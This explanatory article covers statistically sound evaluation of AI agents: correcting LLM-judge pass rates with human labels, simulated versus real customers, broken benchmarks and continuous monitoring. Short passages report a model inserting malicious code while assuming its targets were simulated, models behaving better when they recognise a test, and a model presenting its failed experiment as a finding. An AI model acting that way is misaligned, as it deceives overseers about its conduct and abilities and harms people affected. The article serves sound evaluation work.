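The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. The judge was wrong on 36 of the 200 labelled sessions, or 18%, and its average error was 0.06, so its errors have a variance of 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.2244/2,000 + 0.1764/200 = 0.000994, so its standard error is 3.15 percentage points. People would have to label about 241 sessions to get the same precision without a judge, so the 2,000 automated verdicts add as much precision as about 41 extra human labels.

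A tuned version gets more out of the same data by giving the judge's verdicts a weight:

true rate = human rate on the calibration set + weight × (judge's rate on the unlabelled sessions − judge's rate on the calibration set)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary prediction-powered estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight, which can be calculated from the calibration set, is about 0.58 here. It lowers the standard error to 2.79 points, so the 200 labels combined with the judge's scores are as precise as about 308 labels alone. With enough labels, an estimate that uses the best weight is never less precise than one from the labels alone.

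The table compares this judge with a better one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95. Each cell gives the standard error in points, followed by the number of human labels that would give the same standard error without a judge.

| Method | s = 0.9, c = 0.7 | s = c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 labels alone | 3.46 (200) | 3.46 (200) |
| Error-rate correction | 4.72 (108) | 2.10 (542) |
| Prediction-powered | 3.15 (241) | 1.92 (648) |
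| Prediction-powered, tuned | 2.79 (308) | 1.80 (742) |

With the weaker judge, the error-rate correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. It divides by s + c − 1, which is 0.6 here, so it increases any error in the judge's rate by two thirds. Chen and colleagues prove that the prediction-powered estimate has lower variance than the error-rate correction when both use random samples of the same sessions.

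Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction beats human labels alone. If the judge can score unlimited sessions and its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for an agent that succeeds half the time and at least 93% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. The researchers tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers and found none good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

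To estimate a 60% success rate to within 5 points, a team needs about 369 human labels without a judge, which takes 31 hours at five minutes per session. With 2,000 automated verdicts and the tuned method, it needs about 242 labels (20 hours) with the weaker judge or 85 (7 hours) with the better one. Improving the judge can save far more work than running it on more sessions. If the weaker judge graded 20,000 sessions instead of 2,000, the 200 human labels would be as informative as 323 labels without a judge, up from only 308.

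Real judges have given gains closer to those of the weaker judge. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade 568 conversations in which an AI assistant might have created a security risk. Experts found a risk in about 52.5% of them and the judge in about 65.5%. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the rate from the remaining 100 and the judge's verdicts. The estimates were as precise as those from 143 to 157 expert labels alone. The judge's verdicts alone gave a narrower interval, but it was centred on the wrong figure and usually missed the true rate.

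*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a similar gain for a product search engine. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human-labelled searches reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human labels would give on their own. Having the model grade 3,000 searches helped nearly as much as having it grade 60,000. In a live search system, combining 100 human labels with 8,400 automated ones ranked three versions in the same order as a later test on customers. The automated judge alone couldn't distinguish the versions because it overrated all three.

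### When the calibration set is out of date

The two corrections can give different results if the calibration set comes from a different period. Suppose the judge passes 70% of this month's sessions. The team's 200 labelled sessions, 110 good and 90 bad, are from an earlier month. The judge passed 99 of the good sessions and 27 of the bad, so s is still 0.9 and c is still 0.7.

The error-rate correction gives (0.70 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or 67%. On the calibration set, the judge passed 63% and people passed 55%, an average error of 8 points. Subtracting that error from 70% gives a prediction-powered estimate of 62%.

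If only the mix of good and bad sessions has changed, and the judge is as accurate on each kind as before, the right answer is 67%. Most of this judge's mistakes are bad sessions that it passes. With fewer bad sessions, it makes fewer of these mistakes, and its average error falls from 8 points to about 3, so subtracting the old 8 points overcorrects. Lee and colleagues recommend the error-rate correction for this reason, since teams often label a calibration set once and reuse it on new data.

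If the 200 sessions were instead drawn at random from this month's sessions, the prediction-powered methods would be the better choice, and any difference in the mix would be due to chance. The team can quickly check whether the mix has changed by comparing the judge's pass rate on the calibration set with its rate on the new sessions. Here the rates are 63% and 70%. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in twenty, so the team has reason to suspect that the mix has changed.

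Both estimates are wrong if the judge has become less accurate. Suppose the true rate is still 55% but the agent's failures have become more convincing, as happened with the judge of freelance projects. If the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.70 to about 0.54, the judge will also pass 70% of sessions. The team can't tell from the pass rate which explanation is right, so it needs new labels. It would have to label more than 130 random sessions to find 60 bad ones, and even 60 would barely be enough to detect a drop of that size. The team should then use this new random sample as its calibration set.

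### A limit for judges of strong agents

An automated judge adds less when the agent it grades is better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, considered judges that agree with people no more often than the agent succeeds. They proved that any unbiased way of combining such a judge's pass/fail verdicts with a random sample of human labels gives an estimate no more precise than twice as many human labels would give alone, however many sessions the judge grades.

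The limit comes from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's. If the judge can grade unlimited sessions, n labels are worth at most

n ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the agent's success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 sessions and the judge agrees with people on 90, so there are ten failed sessions and ten judging mistakes. If all ten mistakes are failed sessions that the judge passed, it has passed every session and its verdicts are useless. At best, it caught all ten failures and also failed ten good sessions. Half of its fail verdicts are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and combining its scores with the human labels gives the same precision as 1.8 times as many human labels alone.

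A team can run into this limit as its agent improves, even if its judge stays the same. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 can multiply the value of human labels by up to 5.1 when the agent succeeds 60% of the time, but by at most 1.5 when the agent succeeds 97% of the time.

The researchers also calculated the best possible gains for real judges on exam questions and chatbot answers. With pass/fail verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

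Giving the judge an easier job than the agent's gets around the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the maximum rises to a factor of four. This is often realistic for the refund agent, because checking that a payment matches the agreed amount is much easier than handling the whole conversation, especially if the judge can look up the payment.

The correction is needed even when an automated judge agrees closely with human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a success rate by 10 points. In the worst case, it overstates one agent's rate and understates another's, so its raw scores reliably rank two agents only if their true rates differ by more than 20 points.

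### Why 1,000 labelled steps are not 1,000 labels

Scoring every step in 50 sessions of 20 steps each provides 1,000 labels instead of 50, but steps in one session, like repeated attempts at one task, are not independent. If the agent misunderstands the customer at the start, many of the later steps will be wrong for the same reason.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to grouped data:

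design effect = 1 + r × (B − 1)

Here r is the correlation between labels from the same session, and B is the number of labelled steps per session. If r is 0.2 and B is 20, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 19, or 4.8. The 1,000 steps are as informative as 1,000 ÷ 4.8, or about 208, independent labels, and the true margin of error is 2.2 times what the usual formula gives. A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were as informative as 407 independent ones.

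A team can get more information from the same reviewing time by labeling fewer steps per session and covering more sessions. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a session and one more minute to label each step. In 25 hours, they can label all 20 steps in each of 50 sessions. That gives 1,000 labels, equivalent to 208 independent ones. In about the same time, they could label six randomly chosen steps in each of 94 sessions. That gives only 564 labels, but the design effect falls to 2, so they are equivalent to 282 independent ones.

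The formula assumes that every session has the same number of steps. For sessions of different lengths, Miller gives a more general standard error, which grows when scores from the same session tend to fall on the same side of the average.

A team that uses step labels to correct a score for whole sessions should calculate the correction session by session. Divekar did this for search, where people judged individual results but the score covered the whole search. The method should also work for conversations scored turn by turn, though nobody has tested it on them.

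### Choosing which sessions people label

A simple random sample is the safest choice. Choosing sessions by the judge's verdict can bias the correction. Suppose the team with the weaker judge labels 100 sessions that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, to get plenty of both. The team should find about 82 good sessions among the passes and 18 among the fails. If it treats these 200 as a random sample, it will calculate a sensitivity and specificity of 0.82 each, and the error-rate correction will give 75% instead of 60%. To get the right answer, the team has to weight the proportion of good sessions in each group by that group's share of all sessions: 66% × 0.82 + 34% × 0.18 = 60%.

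Unequal sampling is fine as long as the team records each session's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Merad and colleagues built a free software library, GLIDE, that does this. It supports several ways of choosing sessions:

- **By group:** the team divides sessions by request type, for example, and samples from each group. It can take more from groups where the judge's verdicts vary more.
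- **By uncertainty:** sessions where the judge is less confident get a higher chance of selection, but every session keeps some chance.
- **By cost:** the software uses the prices of a judge's verdict and an expert's review to get the most precise estimate for a given budget.

In the security study, dividing the conversations into five fields, such as finance and programming, worked slightly better than using the judge's confidence. It is also easier to start with because it needs no confidence scores. A team that does use uncertainty should still select some conversations purely at random. One sampling method compared in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) chooses texts by how likely the model is to be wrong about them, but mixes in 10% uniform sampling to keep the results stable.

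Uncertainty scores also combine two reasons for doubt. A judge's score may be uncertain because the judge can't assess the session well, or because experts would disagree about it. Another label helps in the first case but does little in the second. Lail separated the two in an experiment with 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Giving the extra labels to the pairs where the judge lacked knowledge removed 83% more error than giving them to the pairs with the most total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well and doesn't require a statistical model.

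Sometimes a team can control how many good and bad sessions the calibration set contains, for example by adding sessions with known faults. For the error-rate correction, Lee and colleagues recommend roughly

bad sessions ÷ good sessions = (1 ÷ judge's rate − 1) × √((1 − c) ÷ (1 − s))

For the refund judge, this gives about 94 bad sessions and 106 good ones, which would reduce the standard error only from 4.72 to 4.64 points. The mix matters more for a successful agent. If the same judge graded an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, an even split of 200 labels would give a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 4.0 for a random sample. The faults also have to resemble real ones, or the measured specificity won't apply to real sessions.

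### Working with very few labels

All of these methods become less reliable when labels are scarce. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to develop evalstats, a free tool that chooses suitable methods for small samples and applies the prediction-powered correction. The tool doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each version of the system compared.

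Before paying for labels, a team can estimate what they will be worth with the tuned method:

effective labels = labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels ÷ all graded sessions))

For the weaker refund judge, ρ² is 0.385. With 200 labels and 2,200 graded sessions in total, the formula gives 308, as in the earlier table. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which each human label is worth about 1.5 labels, and using only the human labels if ρ² is below 0.2. For pass/fail verdicts, those thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43.

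The labels used for the correction must be separate from those used to improve the judge. If a team adjusts the prompt until the judge agrees with 30 labelled sessions, those sessions will make the judge's error rate look too low. Reading the disagreements and changing a few words of the prompt is enough to cause this.

The correction matters most when a team compares two versions of an agent, because the judge may score one higher for reasons unrelated to quality, such as length. In an example Arawjo built with artificial data, new instructions made an assistant's feedback shorter and raised its quality by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. The judge scored long answers higher, so it rated the two versions as equal. A team would probably have trusted it, because its scores agreed closely with human ones (an intraclass correlation of 0.83). After a correction based on 15 human labels per version,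 the estimated improvement was 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

Tests on automated scores can also find a difference between systems that are equally good. In one simulation with pass/fail scores, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with people, but tests on its raw scores made this mistake about 37% of the time, when they should have made it only 5% of the time.

A judge that matches people on all 30 labelled sessions could still have a true error rate as high as 10%, because the sample is small, but the correction treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented sessions to the labelled set for each version, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. This keeps the estimated bias at zero but makes the interval more realistic.

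*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) handles scarce labels by estimating the agent's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, considering only error rates within a range that the labels support. The range narrows as labels accumulate. The estimate can be slightly biased, but it varies less from sample to sample. Its mean squared error, which reflects both bias and variance, was up to 9% lower than that of the other methods tested. Grouping sessions by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates for each group lowered it by up to 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

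## Whether test scenarios predict work with real users

Human labels can correct a judge's errors, but the corrected success rate applies only to the sessions the judge graded. If those sessions came from prepared scenarios in which a language model played the customer, the agent may do better or worse with real customers.

Supporters of prepared scenarios point out that they are cheap, repeatable and safe. A team can run thousands of them after every change to the agent, and no customer loses money when the agent gets a refund wrong. Critics worry that an agent can raise its score without getting better at the job if the simulated customers are unusually easy to serve or the grading is faulty. Anthropic recommends automated tests as the first line of defence against faults, but warns that they can create false confidence when they don't match real usage.

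### People and simulated customers on the same tasks

The most direct comparison comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The study used τ-bench's grading and its 165 airline and retail tasks, with a single agent based on GPT-5.2, and varied only who played the customer. In one part, 451 people in the United States played the customer in 495 sessions, three for each task. In the other, 31 language models played the same roles.

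The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its sessions with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users. Its highest success rate was 77.8%, but a typical simulator overstated the agent's success by less. Four models specially trained to imitate people gave success rates below 63.6%, but the researchers think this is because those models struggled to follow their instructions, not because they were more realistic.

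Simulated customers were easier to deal with. In one task, where the customer wants to return an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. A human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and nothing else. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave those details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The session with GPT-4o took three turns, and the one with the person took eight. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do in the meantime.

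| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach or ask for something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues score each behaviour by how close its frequency is to the human frequency:

similarity = 2 × the smaller frequency ÷ the sum of the two frequencies × 100

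GPT-4o scores about 7 out of 100 for short messages (2 × 1.0 ÷ 30.0 × 100). An overall index averages the scores for four groups of behaviours with two other scores, which measure how closely the simulator reproduces the agent's success rates with people and how closely its ratings of the agent match theirs. Comparing groups of people with each other gave an index of 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, since Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 72.1.

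A simulator can behave unrealistically and still give roughly the right success rate. The researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels and averaged the gap between simulated and human success rates across them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the average gap was 8 points, the same as the gap between two groups of people, even though its overall index was only 60.3. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average gap was 34 points. A team that cares mainly about the success rate should check that rate directly rather than choose the simulator that sounds most human.

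Telling a simulator to sound more human can make its success rates less accurate. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told a GPT-5 mini simulator to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the average gap between success rates with simulated and real users grew from 18 to 29 points.

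### What the customers thought

After each session, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They considered 70.6% of the officially failed sessions successful, about the same share as for the officially passed sessions (67%). They considered the other 33% of the passed sessions unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Some of that 33% may be correct refusals. The survey let people answer that the agent hadn't completed the task because of a policy it had clearly explained, and 81% of sessions with that answer had officially passed. In those sessions, the agent probably did its job even though the customer didn't get what they wanted.

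Customers' verdicts can't replace checking the database, either. In the wrong-figure session, the customer hears that the refund is $72 and would probably report success, although the shop paid $80. A shop that wants both correct payments and satisfied customers has to measure them separately. The version of τ-bench in the study also has some known faults in its tasks and grading.

A model's ratings can't safely replace those of the people who used the agent. GPT-5.1 read the same sessions and rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did on a three-level scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but judged the task complete slightly less often.

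The participants were acting, so they had no money at stake and may have been more patient than real customers. All of them lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard sessions in which people had played their part badly or filled in the survey carelessly. A shop's real customers include careless ones, so its simulator may match them less closely than these results suggest.

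People also tested only one agent. The study shows that simulated customers can give the wrong success rate, but not whether they would rank two agents wrongly, which a team choosing between versions needs to know.

### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that a simulator could make an agent look worse as well as better. They ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these tasks with the same agent.

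The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. It succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

The way the researchers chose the tasks probably exaggerates this pattern. An agent with a 30% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row 17% of the time. Some of the tasks therefore probably seemed "impossible" because of bad luck, and would have looked easier with any new set of customers, simulated or human. Some of the high success counts were probably also due to luck. New simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the difference is real.

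Comparisons between groups of people don't have this problem, because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks. Among Americans, the agent did much worse with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English than with white participants who spoke Standard American English:

| Customer | Success rate | Average gap from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | – |
| Standard American English speakers | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
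| African American Vernacular English speakers | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between the countries were smaller and could have been due to chance.

The second row shows why a team shouldn't rely on an overall rate to check its simulator. For Standard American English speakers, the simulated and human averages were almost identical, but the simulator was off by about 12 points at a typical level of difficulty. The averages matched because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and those errors would no longer cancel if the shop's real requests were mostly easy or mostly hard.

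Sessions with people also failed for different reasons than sessions with simulators. The researchers read 45 failed sessions of each kind and blamed the agent for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. They blamed the customer for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones, often because people misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A team that studied only simulated failures might concentrate on the agent's tool calls and never notice that its questions confuse people.

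Changing the model that plays the customer can also change the score. The same agent succeeded on 67.0% of all 115 tasks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that upgrades its simulated customer may therefore mistake the effect of the upgrade for an improvement in its agent, unless it also reruns the agent's old version with the new customer.

### Broken tasks and tests

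Even with a perfectly realistic simulated customer, a faulty task or grader can make a test's results wrong. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reported that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. This can happen when the agent should refuse a request and leave the database unchanged, because an agent that returns nothing also leaves it unchanged. The paper found that faults like this can distort a benchmark's results by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent that succeeds 30% of the time could appear to succeed 60% of the time.

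Newer benchmarks have similar problems. After OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. Then, in 2026, it audited the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The auditors found four main defects:

- Some tests require a particular implementation that the task description never mentions, so they reject working code.
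- Some descriptions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that the agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Other tests cover too little of the requested feature, so they accept incomplete work.
- A few descriptions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running its tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming that 200 were broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 of them to be broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so the true number could be higher.

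The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would have to pass a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of those passes could come from tests that cover too little. In other cases, the model may have happened to meet an unstated requirement, or the project's own solution may have been in its training data. The last few points of the score are therefore poor evidence of programming skill.

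The engineers chose inadequate tests as the main defect in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Code that passes such tests may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the passing changes they reviewed.

Such audits are still rare. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published reviews of several benchmarks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI verified one, found three flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been disclosed.

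### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's maintainers, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, rose from 42% to 78% when the model ran in Claude Code instead of the maintainers' own harness, CORE-Agent. Correcting the grading raised the score to 95%.

The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range based on the variation between those runs. But if all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range excluded even harmless rounding differences. Other tasks allowed an interpretation the maintainers hadn't considered. They regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped one that depended on a dataset no longer online.

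Few of these faults mattered when the best agents scored about 20%, because the agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. As agents improve, the tasks they still fail are more likely to be broken. Anthropic advises that if a leading model fails a task every time over many attempts, the task is more likely to be at fault than the model.

The harness affected different models in different ways. These scores are from before the maintainers corrected the grading:

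| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 leads with one harness and comes last with the other. The maintainers don't know why, but they suggest that the newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models may now hinder newer ones.

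Results on SWE-bench Pro show a similar effect. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested GPT-5.4 and its smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, in two harnesses. In one that offered only a command line, the larger model led by 13 points. In OpenAI's Codex, the nano model's score rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, and the larger model's lead shrank to less than 3 points. A shop that chose a model from the command-line result might pay for the larger one when the cheaper one would do nearly as well in its own software, so it should test models in the harness its customers will use.

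### Tests drawn from real work

Epoch AI tried a more realistic test, using tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

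That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work, because the requirements they missed were often the hardest, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An automated check could have confirmed that the experiment ran and produced a report, but someone had to understand the experiment to see that its conclusion was wrong.

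A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many public benchmarks.

Two models can tie on such an index while having different strengths. Lee compared the previous versions of these models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The index also relies on tasks that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement.

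Epoch's tasks are few and come from one small organisation, so a 17-point lead there doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is the better choice for processing refunds. The result supports using Epoch's method more than it supports choosing either model. A shop could do something similar by having its own support staff grade each candidate model on a few dozen past requests.

### Agents that recognise a test

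A realistic task may still give a misleading result if the agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. In the replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too.

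The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation isn't real, because that belief may be wrong, as it was in the original incident. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but AISI (2026) found that they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

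A refund agent might also behave differently in a test in subtle ways, such as checking eligibility more carefully when the customer's email address ends in "example.com". The shop can look for this by comparing how often the agent makes the check in tests and in live sessions with similar requests. If the rates are 99% in tests and 90% in live sessions, the tests make the agent look more reliable than it is, even if it never mentions being tested.

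### Building better scenarios

Anthropic suggests drawing the first tests from the team's manual checks, known bugs and customer complaints, and giving priority to the failures that affect users most. For example, a refund that went wrong last month makes a good test because it shows what a real customer asked for and how the agent failed.

Test scenarios collected from past failures are harder than ordinary requests. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of routine requests and 50% of difficult ones. If half the test scenarios are difficult, it will score 72.5%. If only a tenth of real requests are difficult, it will succeed on 90.5% of them. The team should report the two groups separately and, for an overall estimate, weight each by its share of real requests.

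The scenarios should also include cases where the agent should not act. While developing web search for Claude, Anthropic found that testing only questions that needed a search could produce a model that searched for almost everything. It therefore added questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. For the refund agent, the ineligible orders and unwilling customers that expose skipped checks are also cases where it should not act.

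Test cases with ineligible requests can also reward an agent for doing nothing. If 20 of 100 requests are ineligible and the grader checks only the database, an agent that never acts will score 20%. The team should require the agent to explain each refusal, and report results for eligible and ineligible requests separately.

Every task also needs a reference solution that passes all its graders, to show that the task is possible. The description must include everything the graders check. Anthropic cites a Terminal-Bench task that involved writing a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests looked in one particular place. In some of METR's tasks, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one and so penalised models that followed the instructions. A person who attempts the task from the description alone should notice such faults quickly.

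Doing all of this well takes a lot of work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for its coding benchmark based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The company says its graders accept bad code 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro's. Cognition sells coding agents and made this comparison itself, but its approach avoids a problem OpenAI identified, where tests written to check one developer's change may reject other correct solutions.

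Simulated customers need checking too. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The team should check whether its agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated customers. The human conversations used to test the simulator should be separate from those used to improve it, as with a judge's calibration set.

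The human sample doesn't have to be huge, but its size limits what the team can conclude. One session on each of 100 tasks gives a margin of error of about 9 points around a success rate of 64%, which is enough to reveal a gap as large as the 14 points between people and the simulator that produced the highest success rate, but not one of 3 or 4 points. The sample should include speakers of different dialects and people who rarely use AI, since results from one kind of customer can hide poor service to another.

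### Checking the tests against real customers

Neither simulated-user study can show whether τ-bench predicts an agent's success in a real shop, because even the human customers in those studies were role-playing. To find out, a shop would run several versions of its agent through the tests and record the predicted success rates. It would then randomly assign real customers to the versions and have people grade a sample of each version's sessions by the same standard, without knowing which version they were grading or how it had scored in the tests.

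The number of versions matters as much as the number of sessions. A random ranking would put three versions in the right order one time in six, and five versions one time in 120. The versions also have to differ enough for the shop to measure the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 92%, the shop would need graded sessions from about 3,200 customers per version, so it would be easier to begin with versions whose success rates are likely to be further apart.

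Test scores can be too high and still be useful. Suppose a shop tests two versions of its agent, which score 80% and 85% but succeed with 70% and 75% of customers. The scores are 10 points too high, but they rank the versions correctly, and the shop can subtract 10 points from future scores if the gap between tests and real use stays the same. If the versions instead succeed with 74% and 71% of customers, the test scores rank them in the wrong order, and subtracting the same number from both scores would not change that order.

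The shop should repeat the comparison for each main type of request, since the tests might predict how well the agent handles refunds but not exchanges. It should also include versions of the agent built after the team began using the tests to guide its work, because scores may track customers' results closely at first but less closely as the team tunes the agent to the test scenarios.

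## One-off testing or continuous evaluation

A shop that has checked its tests against real customers knows how far to trust those tests for its current agent. It must still decide whether to test once, before release, or to keep measuring afterwards. Testing on prepared tasks before release is called *offline evaluation*, and scoring real sessions after release is called *online evaluation*.

A fixed offline test is repeatable and safe for customers, and its scores can be compared across versions. If two versions of the refund agent attempt the same 100 tasks from the same starting database, a difference between their scores can't come from the tasks. A difference between live scores can, since one version may have served customers in a quiet month and the other just after Christmas.

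The argument for continuous evaluation is that a test score may soon be out of date. This can happen when the provider updates the model, an engineer rewrites the prompt, the payment tool starts returning a different error message, or the shop extends its return window. Even if the team changes nothing, customers can start asking for things nobody tested.

### From prepared tests to live sessions and back

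Anthropic divides prepared tests into two suites. A *capability suite* contains tasks the agent struggles with, so its pass rate should start low. A *regression suite* contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%. For the refund agent, the capability suite might include partial returns of orders paid for with several vouchers, and the regression suite would include simple lamp returns. Once the agent reliably handles a capability task, the team moves it to the regression suite.

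The team works on the agent until its capability score improves, and runs the regression suite on every change to the prompt, tools or model. A new prompt that fixes voucher refunds may break ordinary ones, so a drop in the regression score deserves attention even when the capability score rises.

A version that passes then goes to a small share of customers in a trial release. If nothing goes wrong, the shop releases it to everyone and continues to score live sessions. Coded checks can run on every session and an LLM judge on a random sample. People then label a random part of that sample, because the team needs their labels to correct the judge's pass rate. Anthropic also advises reading some transcripts every week and reviewing customers' complaints continually.

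The last stage turns failures into new tests. Suppose a live check finds that the agent refunded $80 for a lamp when the customer had agreed to $72. A reviewer reads the transcript and finds that the agent took the list price from the order record. The team recreates the order in the test database without the customer's personal details, writes instructions for a simulated customer, and records a $72 refund as the reference state. Before fixing the agent, the team should confirm that the faulty version fails the new test, because if it passes, the test hasn't captured the fault.

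Some checks suit single steps and others whole sessions:

| Stage | On each step | On the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Are the tool calls valid? Did the eligibility check come before the payment? | Does the database match the reference state? Does the agent succeed in every attempt? |
| Every live session | Did a call fail? Does the payment equal the agreed amount? | How long did it take and what did it cost? Did the customer return with the same problem? |
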